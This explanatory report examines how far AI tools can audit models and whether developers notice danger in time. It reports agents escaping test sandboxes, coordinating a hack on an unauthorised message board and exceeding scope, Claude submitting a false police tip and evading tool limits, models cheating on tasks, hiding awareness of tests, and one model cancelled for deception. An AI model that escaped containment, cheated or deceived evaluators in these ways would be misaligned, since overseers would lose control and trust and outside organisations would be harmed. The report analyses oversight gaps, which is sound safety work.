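To find out how reliable the tools are, Karvonen and colleagues needed natural behaviour with causes that anyone could check. Their method, published in August 2026, is called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits):

1. A target model answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
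3. An agent edits the prompt, has the target answer it another 30 times, and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It usually runs 10 to 15 such experiments.
4. A judge model checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

For example, when Google's Gemma 3 27B described a short piece of code that generates random numbers, it got the range of possible numbers wrong in 26 of 30 answers. The names of two parameters, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 answers.

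The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction task. A second agent read the original transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep chance variation from deciding the answer, the test included only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The agent answered either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of an internal tool.

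They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that the agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows how much each tool changed this score for Gemma, depending on how many times the agent could use it.

| Tool | Up to 2 uses | Up to 5 uses | Up to 10 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
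| Activation oracle | −0.002 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | −0.008 | −0.012 | −0.006 |
| Sparse autoencoder | +0.003 | −0.005 | −0.001 |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. The tools didn't help with a second target, Qwen3 8B, either. The main predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, and replacing it with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't change the result. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, without success. They had good reason to want a different result, because Karvonen led the development of activation oracles and two of his co-authors were among the lead developers of natural-language autoencoders.

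The tools affected the agent's predictions, but the misleading outputs cancelled out the helpful ones. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the outputs of natural-language autoencoders explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

This helps explain why results had looked better in tests with planted behaviour. Narrow training makes a model represent something that doesn't belong in the conversation. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, for instance, an auditor can look for a concept that is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the text. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the text, along with many other things the model represents, so it doesn't stand out.

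Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether internal tools had been necessary in four published case studies, including the one about switching languages. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The cause reported in the case study was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time, and every time in six of the eight combinations of model and case. A tool that picked the right cause from a list of good guesses would still be valuable, but CHIVE tested a similar ability and found no benefit.

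CHIVE did not test steering, which means changing the target's activations. The agent could only read them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Nobody knows how high a score is possible, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. The task is also a proxy, because anyone who can edit the prompt can see what happens without an internal tool.

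The result also fits the evidence on test awareness. An auditor can detect that a model represents its situation as a test by finding one concept in its activations, but explaining a behaviour requires working out which of many concepts caused it. Natural-language autoencoders may be fairly good at detection and still be poor at explanation. An auditor needs both, because a model that recognised a test may have behaved well for another reason.

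### When agents do the interpretability research

Automating interpretability research, which takes a lot of expert labour, might lead to better tools. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six problems that human researchers had already worked on. Each problem concerned a circuit, a group of a model's components that together perform a task, such as predicting the name of the person who receives a gift. The agent ran its own experiments and described what each component did, and a judge model compared these descriptions with the published ones.

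The agent appeared competitive with the experts, but it did no better overall than a simpler system that received one fixed batch of results and couldn't run experiments. Some of the published answers were also questionable, which cast doubt on the comparison. For example, researchers had labelled one component as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary passages it gave that token the most attention only 42% of the time.

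Claude had also memorised at least one of the published circuits and could list its components without any experiments. But it did use the experimental results to some extent, since its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of them were random noise.

Haklay and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't need an expert's answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. By this measure, the agent's groupings were better than random ones but, on average, worse than the experts' in all five tasks where they applied it.

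The largest model in this study had 7 billion parameters. For a new frontier model, reviewers would have no published answer to check an explanation against, and they could easily accept it because it sounded plausible. Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of error from automated alignment research in general.

### How close the tools are to the 2027 target

Many of the tools already exist, and developers are using some of them. Anthropic has released the code for natural-language autoencoders, with trained versions for several open models. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute has used it too (Anthropic, *Petri 2.0*, 2026). AI has therefore reached the help threshold for searching a model's behaviour for problems. Petri's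 developers still have to keep up with models that recognise when they are being tested. Version 2.0, released in January 2026, added measures against this and 70 scenarios. By May, Anthropic had an add-on that runs the tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software.

The usefulness of the internal tools is much less certain. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed interpretability research in November and concluded that its usefulness for safety is still debated. They say the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. Even so, they expect such analysis to remain indispensable in the near term, because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss. Their best example is the "sleeper agent", a model that researchers have trained to misbehave only in response to a particular trigger. Standard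 tests can miss this behaviour, but a probe of the model's activations can detect it. This is a strong argument for examining a model's internals, though researchers had again planted the behaviour, which may have made it easier to detect than one that arose naturally.

Barez and colleagues worry most about false confidence. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no mechanism for deception and declares the model safe. Suppose the team had started out thinking there was a 20% chance of such a mechanism. Even if it was certain to recognise the mechanism in the part it examined, the remaining probability would be

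0.2 × 0.7 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 15%

Examining 90% of the computations would bring it down to 2.4%. But researchers can't yet do this calculation for a frontier model, because they can't measure what share of its computations they have examined.

Anthropic has until the end of 2027 at the latest to meet Amodei's goal, and the published results fall far short of it. AuditBench's best tool, which doesn't use the model's internals, found 58% of planted behaviours with ten guesses each, which is hardly reliable. Stronger investigators could do considerably better. CHIVE found no benefit, which is more worrying for the goal because its predictors were among the best models available and the behaviour was natural.

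The compute required is a further obstacle to using internal tools on large models. Barez and colleagues report that one method of tracing circuits already takes thousands of GPU-hours on a model with 9 billion parameters, and they consider it intractable for frontier models. Simple probes need little compute but give only coarse information. A natural-language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. At 300 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating 3 million tokens. Anthropic says this makes the tool impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

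Experiments on behaviour are much cheaper. A full CHIVE investigation costs about $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, and a run over 4,714 prompts costs about $3,300. A developer could run these experiments on a large sample of a new model's conversations, then use the expensive internal tools on the few that remained unexplained. This would miss any bad behaviour that didn't appear in the sample, which is what developers most want internal tools to find.

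## Whether developers notice danger in time

An auditing tool may reveal a problem, but somebody still has to understand the result and change what the company is doing. Even if AI becomes useful for safety long before it becomes dangerous, a developer who doesn't know where the danger threshold is could train past it. Two of Carlsmith's three security factors, risk evaluation and capability restraint, are about avoiding this.

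### From a test to a restriction

A developer has four things to do. It tests the model, interprets the results, decides whether they call for action, and then restricts something, for instance by delaying a release, cutting off internet access or stopping a training run. Capabilities usually keep growing in the meantime, so the developer has to start while its models are still some way below the danger threshold:

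(danger threshold − warning level) ÷ capability growth per year ≥ time between tests + time to test, interpret, decide and restrict

The warning level is the capability at which the developer starts to act. The time between tests matters because a model could cross that level the day after a test. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

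Suppose the interval is six months and the four steps together take five. In the earlier example, the danger threshold is 130 and capability grows by 10 points a year, so the warning level can be no higher than about 121. If growth doubles, the limit falls to about 112. If growth quadruples, it falls to about 93. That is below the help threshold of 100, so the developer would need to act before AI could give it any substantial help. If tests understate a model's capability by five points, each of these limits falls by five.

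### The incidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that there were roughly 700 agents and that OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

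At least one agent wrote that the hack was outside the intended scope, then carried on because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing it. Investigators read this passage afterwards, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes it. Developers could have understood it at the time without a new interpretability tool, but they had to be reading the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't yet cover every run.

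The investigators had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". This is a small example of the problem with assuming that AI help with safety will arrive before it is needed. The incident was already too large for people to analyse by hand, but the AI systems available weren't yet reliable.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Within nine days, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts among about 141,000, and the agent missed some. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

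The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. People could not have read that many transcripts, so AI was useful for this safety work. But the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic began looking only because another company had reported a problem of its own.

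In October, Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction on data that required a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the earlier break-ins and calls their impact minimal. It has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

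In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a Philadelphia police website to submit a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and seems to have done no harm, but according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Working out what an incident means can take as long as detecting it. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines what the runs reveal about the model's alignment, came out on October 23.

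Meanwhile, people were drawing conclusions without a full analysis. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin notes that Anthropic told Congress its hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked this back. A misconfigured test had connected Claude to the internet, but whether a well-aligned model would have noticed and stopped is a separate question. The answer affects what a developer should restrict, because repairing the test is enough if the fault lay only there.

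The table gives one or two examples of each kind of delay.

| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Anthropic finds the January break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | About 7 months |
| Notice and report | Anthropic reports the false police tip | About 2 months |
| Test | METR studies the speed of research at Anthropic | 11 weeks |
| Interpret | Anthropic assesses the Mythos 5 runs after the UK institute's report | 80 days |
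| Decide | OpenAI announces slower development after disclosing the Hugging Face incident | 28 days |
| Restrict | OpenAI strengthens GPT-6 Astra's protections before release | Several weeks |

X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) dates the announcement in the fifth row to August 18 and adds that the hack had surprised OpenAI's officials. These cases are unusual, some steps can overlap, and a company facing an emergency would presumably move faster. Still, only ten weeks separated GPT-5.6's preview from GPT-6 Astra, so several of these delays are as long as a model generation.

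### When a model recognises a test

Developers want to find dangerous behaviour in tests, before it affects anyone. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test makes this harder, because it will look safer than it is.

Anthropic's probes suggest that Claude Mythos Preview recognised tests in 29% of transcripts but mentioned this in only about 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 showed signs of test awareness much more often in tests than in real conversations. This is perhaps more worrying, because it suggests that the model could sometimes tell tests from ordinary use, which it would need to do to save its good behaviour for tests.

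How much this weakens a test depends on how often the model recognises one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned. If it is, it misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and never in a test it recognises. An aligned model never misbehaves. The developer runs 50 tests and the model passes them all. If r is the share of tests a misaligned model recognises, its chance of passing all 50 is

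(1 − 0.1 × (1 − r))⁵⁰

| Share of tests recognised | Chance that a misaligned model passes all 50 | Probability of misalignment after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 29% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 19% |

At 29% the tests are still very informative, but at 99% they give the developer almost no information. A developer who counted only the awareness that a model like Mythos Preview mentions would use 1% for r and get a probability of 0.14% instead of the correct 0.6%.

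The calculation assumes that a model behaves perfectly in every test it recognises, which is pessimistic. When Anthropic suppressed the signal of test awareness inside Mythos Preview, misaligned behaviour increased only modestly. The calculation also assumes that each test has an independent chance of going unrecognised, which is optimistic. If a model recognises a whole family of tests by their style, running more tests from that family won't help.

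More capable models will probably notice subtler clues that they are being tested, such as an implausible company name or a file that is too convenient. Developers would then need more realistic tests to learn as much as before. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, according to Axios.

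A model that mistakes a real system for a test may also do dangerous things there that it would otherwise avoid. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access.

Results from outside testers show how much models differ. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes 25 scenarios for measuring how often AI agents cheat on their tasks.

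| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The cheating rates of the two Google models differ by a factor of nearly eight, so even a developer's own record is a poor guide to its next model. Cheating on a task is much less serious than scheming, and a low score could partly reflect a model's ability to recognise Gray Swan's scenarios. But the high scores are hard to dismiss, because those agents cheat in more than half of their runs, and anyone who used them for safety research would have to check nearly everything they did. Even a rate of 0.8% is a lot for a company that runs agents in bulk, since it would mean 800 cases in every 100,000 runs.

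### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's August report covers models up to July 15, the most capable of which was an internal model slightly ahead of Mythos 5. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder misalignment. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low previously.

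In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with it as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

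This agreement is much less reassuring than the headline rating implies. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, that safety lasts only until somebody trains a more capable one. A developer could then repeat the assessment with the same methods and again conclude that the risk was low.

The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. The review appeared 97 days after the end of the period the report covers, and by then Anthropic had released newer models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz also considers this a long lag at the current pace of progress.

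Earlier reviews by METR had a related weakness. In May, METR examined Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Among other problems, the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Claude Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

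In its review of the sabotage risk from the same model, METR (2026) also relied partly on experience after release, writing that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Such experience is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it can't help anyone decide whether to release a model that might cause a catastrophe in its first week. It is also weak evidence about a model that is waiting for a better opportunity.

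### Acting on a forecast

A developer can gain time by acting on what it expects from its next models instead of waiting for test results. Anthropic did this on November 10, 2026, when it announced in an amended S-1 (the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public) that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

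Anthropic lowered its warning level in the inequality above. Forecasts can be wrong, so a company that acts on them will sometimes take precautions too early, but this usually does much less harm than taking them too late. However, companies may find it easier to admit that they are near a threshold than that they have already crossed it, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic's warning may not have been early.

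Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If they had, the announcement came almost four months after the crossing it was supposed to precede. Outsiders can't determine whether they had, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its separate assessment of research speed.

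The company also wrote the threshold itself and revised it between its February and August reports. Revising a threshold can be reasonable when the old wording turns out to measure the wrong thing, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has become more dangerous or the definition has changed.

Forecasting is harder when abilities arrive suddenly. Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, a lower one for existing weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, but it judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

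Developers may not notice danger in time because a test measures only a model that already exists. With a warning level of 121 and a danger threshold of 130, a developer whose models improve by four points at a time will see at least one model in between. If they improve by 12 points at a time, the developer could go from 119 to 131 and get no warning before crossing the threshold. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its own misalignment assessment. Testing partly trained copies of a model would make the steps smaller, but it would do little to catch an ability that appeared only after training, when somebody gave the model better tools.

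### Deciding to stop

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a release in time. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, only a month after GPT-6 Astra, and expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, OpenAI then found what it considered high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them first. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model.

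This is good evidence that a large company will act on alignment tests even when doing so is expensive. Any awareness the model had of being tested evidently didn't stop the tests from revealing a problem. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker. But the case doesn't show how many problems such tests miss, since a model that hid its deception better would have passed.

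OpenAI has also gone ahead after a warning. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that in August it classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity but still planned a wide release. OpenAI strengthened the model's protections first. Reaching a threshold can thus lead to better countermeasures instead of a halt, and the developer then has to judge whether those countermeasures are good enough.

Cancelling a release removes only some of the danger, because a company may keep using the model internally. The Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company wants development to be safe both inside the company and when it ships a model to users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodic assessments of a whole company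 are much more promising for misalignment risk than assessments of a single model at its public release. Such assessments could include unreleased models and how staff use them.

Companies currently decide largely for themselves when to report worrying behaviour, as Axios points out, and they can change their own rules. One of Calvin's criticisms is that Anthropic dropped from its safety policy a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility, and pointed to costly decisions it had made for safety, such as delaying Mythos.

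In September Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving embedded outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR is understaffed and has close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

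Gyges is right about authority but underestimates what access can achieve. METR has published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed, and Anthropic discovered the January break-in only because it was preparing records for METR to examine. An embedded evaluator could help a company notice and interpret a problem sooner, but it couldn't do much to make the company decide faster. A bank's supervisors can order the bank to change course, whereas METR has no such power over Anthropic and can publish only what Anthropic allows.

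## Software security and cryptography

Finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing it and attacking it. In software security, AI therefore becomes useful to defenders at about the same capability level at which it becomes dangerous, and defenders can't count on a long period in which it can help but not harm. They will have a head start only if someone gives them the model before attackers can use it.

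Security also has better records than other areas of AI safety. People count the flaws AI finds and record the fixes, so it is possible to check how much of a defence exists and, less precisely, how much of it is in use.

### Finding, fixing and installing

To defend against a software flaw, somebody has to find it, write a fix (a patch) and test that the patch works without breaking anything else, and then everyone who runs the program has to install it. Different people often do these steps. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, and they may not know which organisations depend on it. Attackers need only a flaw and a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), and they don't have to wait for anyone else.

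Defenders are in time if

defenders' head start ≥ time to find + time to fix and test + time to install

The head start is the time between defenders getting an AI that can find the flaw and attackers getting one.

In published figures, installing patches takes much longer than finding flaws or fixing them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks in early 2026. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an average of two weeks for patching a serious flaw found by a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. For installation, healthcare organisations take an average of 491 days to patch software, according to Jen Roberts, an official at the US health research agency ARPA-H, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch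 Dangerous IT Flaws*.

The total is 14 + 14 + 491 = 519 days. Open-weight models trail by four to seven months on hacking tasks. If attackers had to wait that long, the head start would be roughly 120 to 210 days, and an average hospital would be 309 to 399 days late. If AI found and fixed the flaw instantly, the hospital would still be at least 281 days late.

These durations come from different kinds of software, and hospitals presumably install urgent patches faster than routine ones. But the installation time is so much longer than the others that the conclusion would hold despite large errors in these figures. To be in time with a seven-month head start, the hospital would have to install the patch within 182 days, a little over a third of the average.

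Publishing a patch can also increase the risk to systems that haven't installed it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Users then have to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. The software industry conventionally publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner. A hospital that took the average 491 days to install the patch would be running the flawed version for more than 14 months after the details were published.

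### The AI Cyber Challenge

The US military research agency DARPA tested the first three steps in its AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025). Teams built systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs. The academic review *SoK* (2026) describes the systems as fully autonomous, meaning nobody helped them during the contest.

For the AIxCC final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in software with 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the seven finalists found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. DARPA's results page gives higher figures for the final, 86% and 68%. The same counts would produce those percentages if the total were 63 flaws.

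The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C, a language used for much of the internet's basic software. The sample is small, but it suggests that skill at planted flaws doesn't carry over evenly to real ones.

The contest showed that software could do in under an hour what had often taken people weeks. But in the hospital example, cutting the patching time from two weeks to 45 minutes would shorten the total by less than 3%. Contestants didn't have to persuade an overworked volunteer to accept a patch or get anyone to install it.

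DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million in prizes for using their systems on important software and working with its maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 flaws by the time the programme ended in March 2026. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reports that DARPA openly released four of the seven tools immediately for defenders to use and planned to release the others within weeks. Open release gives small organisations access to tools even if no company would select them for early access, but attackers get the tools on the same day.

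### Project Glasswing

Anthropic instead withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing, announced on April 7, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Eleven other organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on, so that one repair would protect many people.

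By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 while testing the model on a new version of Firefox. The programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

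Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table combines the Cloud Security Alliance's May figures for reports and patches with later figures from Anthropic's dashboard for this work (Anthropic, 2026). The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
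| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are false alarms and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

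The average of two weeks per patch looks too optimistic for the hospital example. It presumably covers only patched flaws, and by late May those were 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported. The remaining flaws will raise the average once they are fixed. Many of the reports were recent, but Anthropic acknowledged that the low number of patches also reflected a real problem. Several maintainers had said they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

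Organisations that own their code have moved much faster. Anthropic's business customers used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of a new security product. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A company can decide on, test and install a patch to its own software without waiting for a volunteer. AI capability doesn't mainly explain the difference, since the customers used a weaker model than Mythos Preview.

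Even when maintainers patch a flaw promptly, users stay exposed until the fix reaches their devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source security library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers have patched it, but device manufacturers then have to include the new version in an update, and owners have to install that update. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, so its count of 629 doesn't show how many users are protected.

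### What the flaw counts are worth

Some security specialists think Anthropic's numbers overstate what Glasswing has achieved. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has followed the project since its launch. His September analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

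Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed as real flaws, but that figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and ones that maintainers decide not to fix. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity gives the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

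Garrity also counts 217 fixes, about a third of Anthropic's 629. His figure comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which doesn't match the company's dashboard. The ledger probably understates the total, because Garrity himself has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic's work. Both counts of fixes are less than 2% of the 37,966 candidates.

Only two of those 442 flaws are known to have been used in real attacks, which Garrity takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally be a sign of success, since flaws are found early so that they can be fixed before anyone attacks. Mythos Preview was also unavailable to most attackers during these months, so the number is weak evidence of what would have happened if everyone had received the model in April.

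Garrity's data on duplicates matter more for timing. Between early September and early November, findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. Some of the increase may be late bookkeeping, because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches. But if other researchers are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue, criminals can find them too. Garrity had already identified 18 flaws that somebody patched before Anthropic reported them.

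In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing the details. The UK AI Security Institute's tests count against the first claim, because Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. But if Schneier were right, defenders would be worse off than Anthropic thinks, because withholding one model gives them no head start if attackers can use an equally good one.

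When Anthropic expanded Glasswing, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting and fixing them and installing the patches. It also plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, EconoTimes reports. If details came out 30 days after a report regardless of when a patch arrived, a patch that took two weeks to write would leave users 16 days to install it. A shorter wait before disclosure makes sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw soon anyway, but it will hurt the users who are slowest to update.

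### What sets the head start

Developers can create a head start by deciding who gets a model. At first, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to its partners. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second programme for security professionals in October and set up three levels of access.

Anthropic now relies more on safeguards than on staggered release dates to give defenders an advantage. It released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 together on November 9 and describes them as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while security organisations have to apply for Mythos. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos is better than its predecessor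 at finding flaws. Defenders with access to Mythos can therefore use it for tasks that Fable refuses, but they didn't get the model any earlier than the public did. Their advantage lasts only while Fable's safeguards hold, and outside testers have repeatedly broken other models' safeguards through automated and manual red-teaming.

Staged access also favours large organisations. A small hospital chain is unlikely to qualify for the strongest model and probably has nobody to run it. It benefits when its suppliers fix their products, but it still has to install the updates.

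Open-weight models limit any head start based on access. Attackers could download a model with similar hacking skills an estimated four to seven months after the launch of Glasswing, between August and November 2026. Some won't need to wait that long, because a government may have a capable model of its own and a criminal may get past the safeguards on a closed one.

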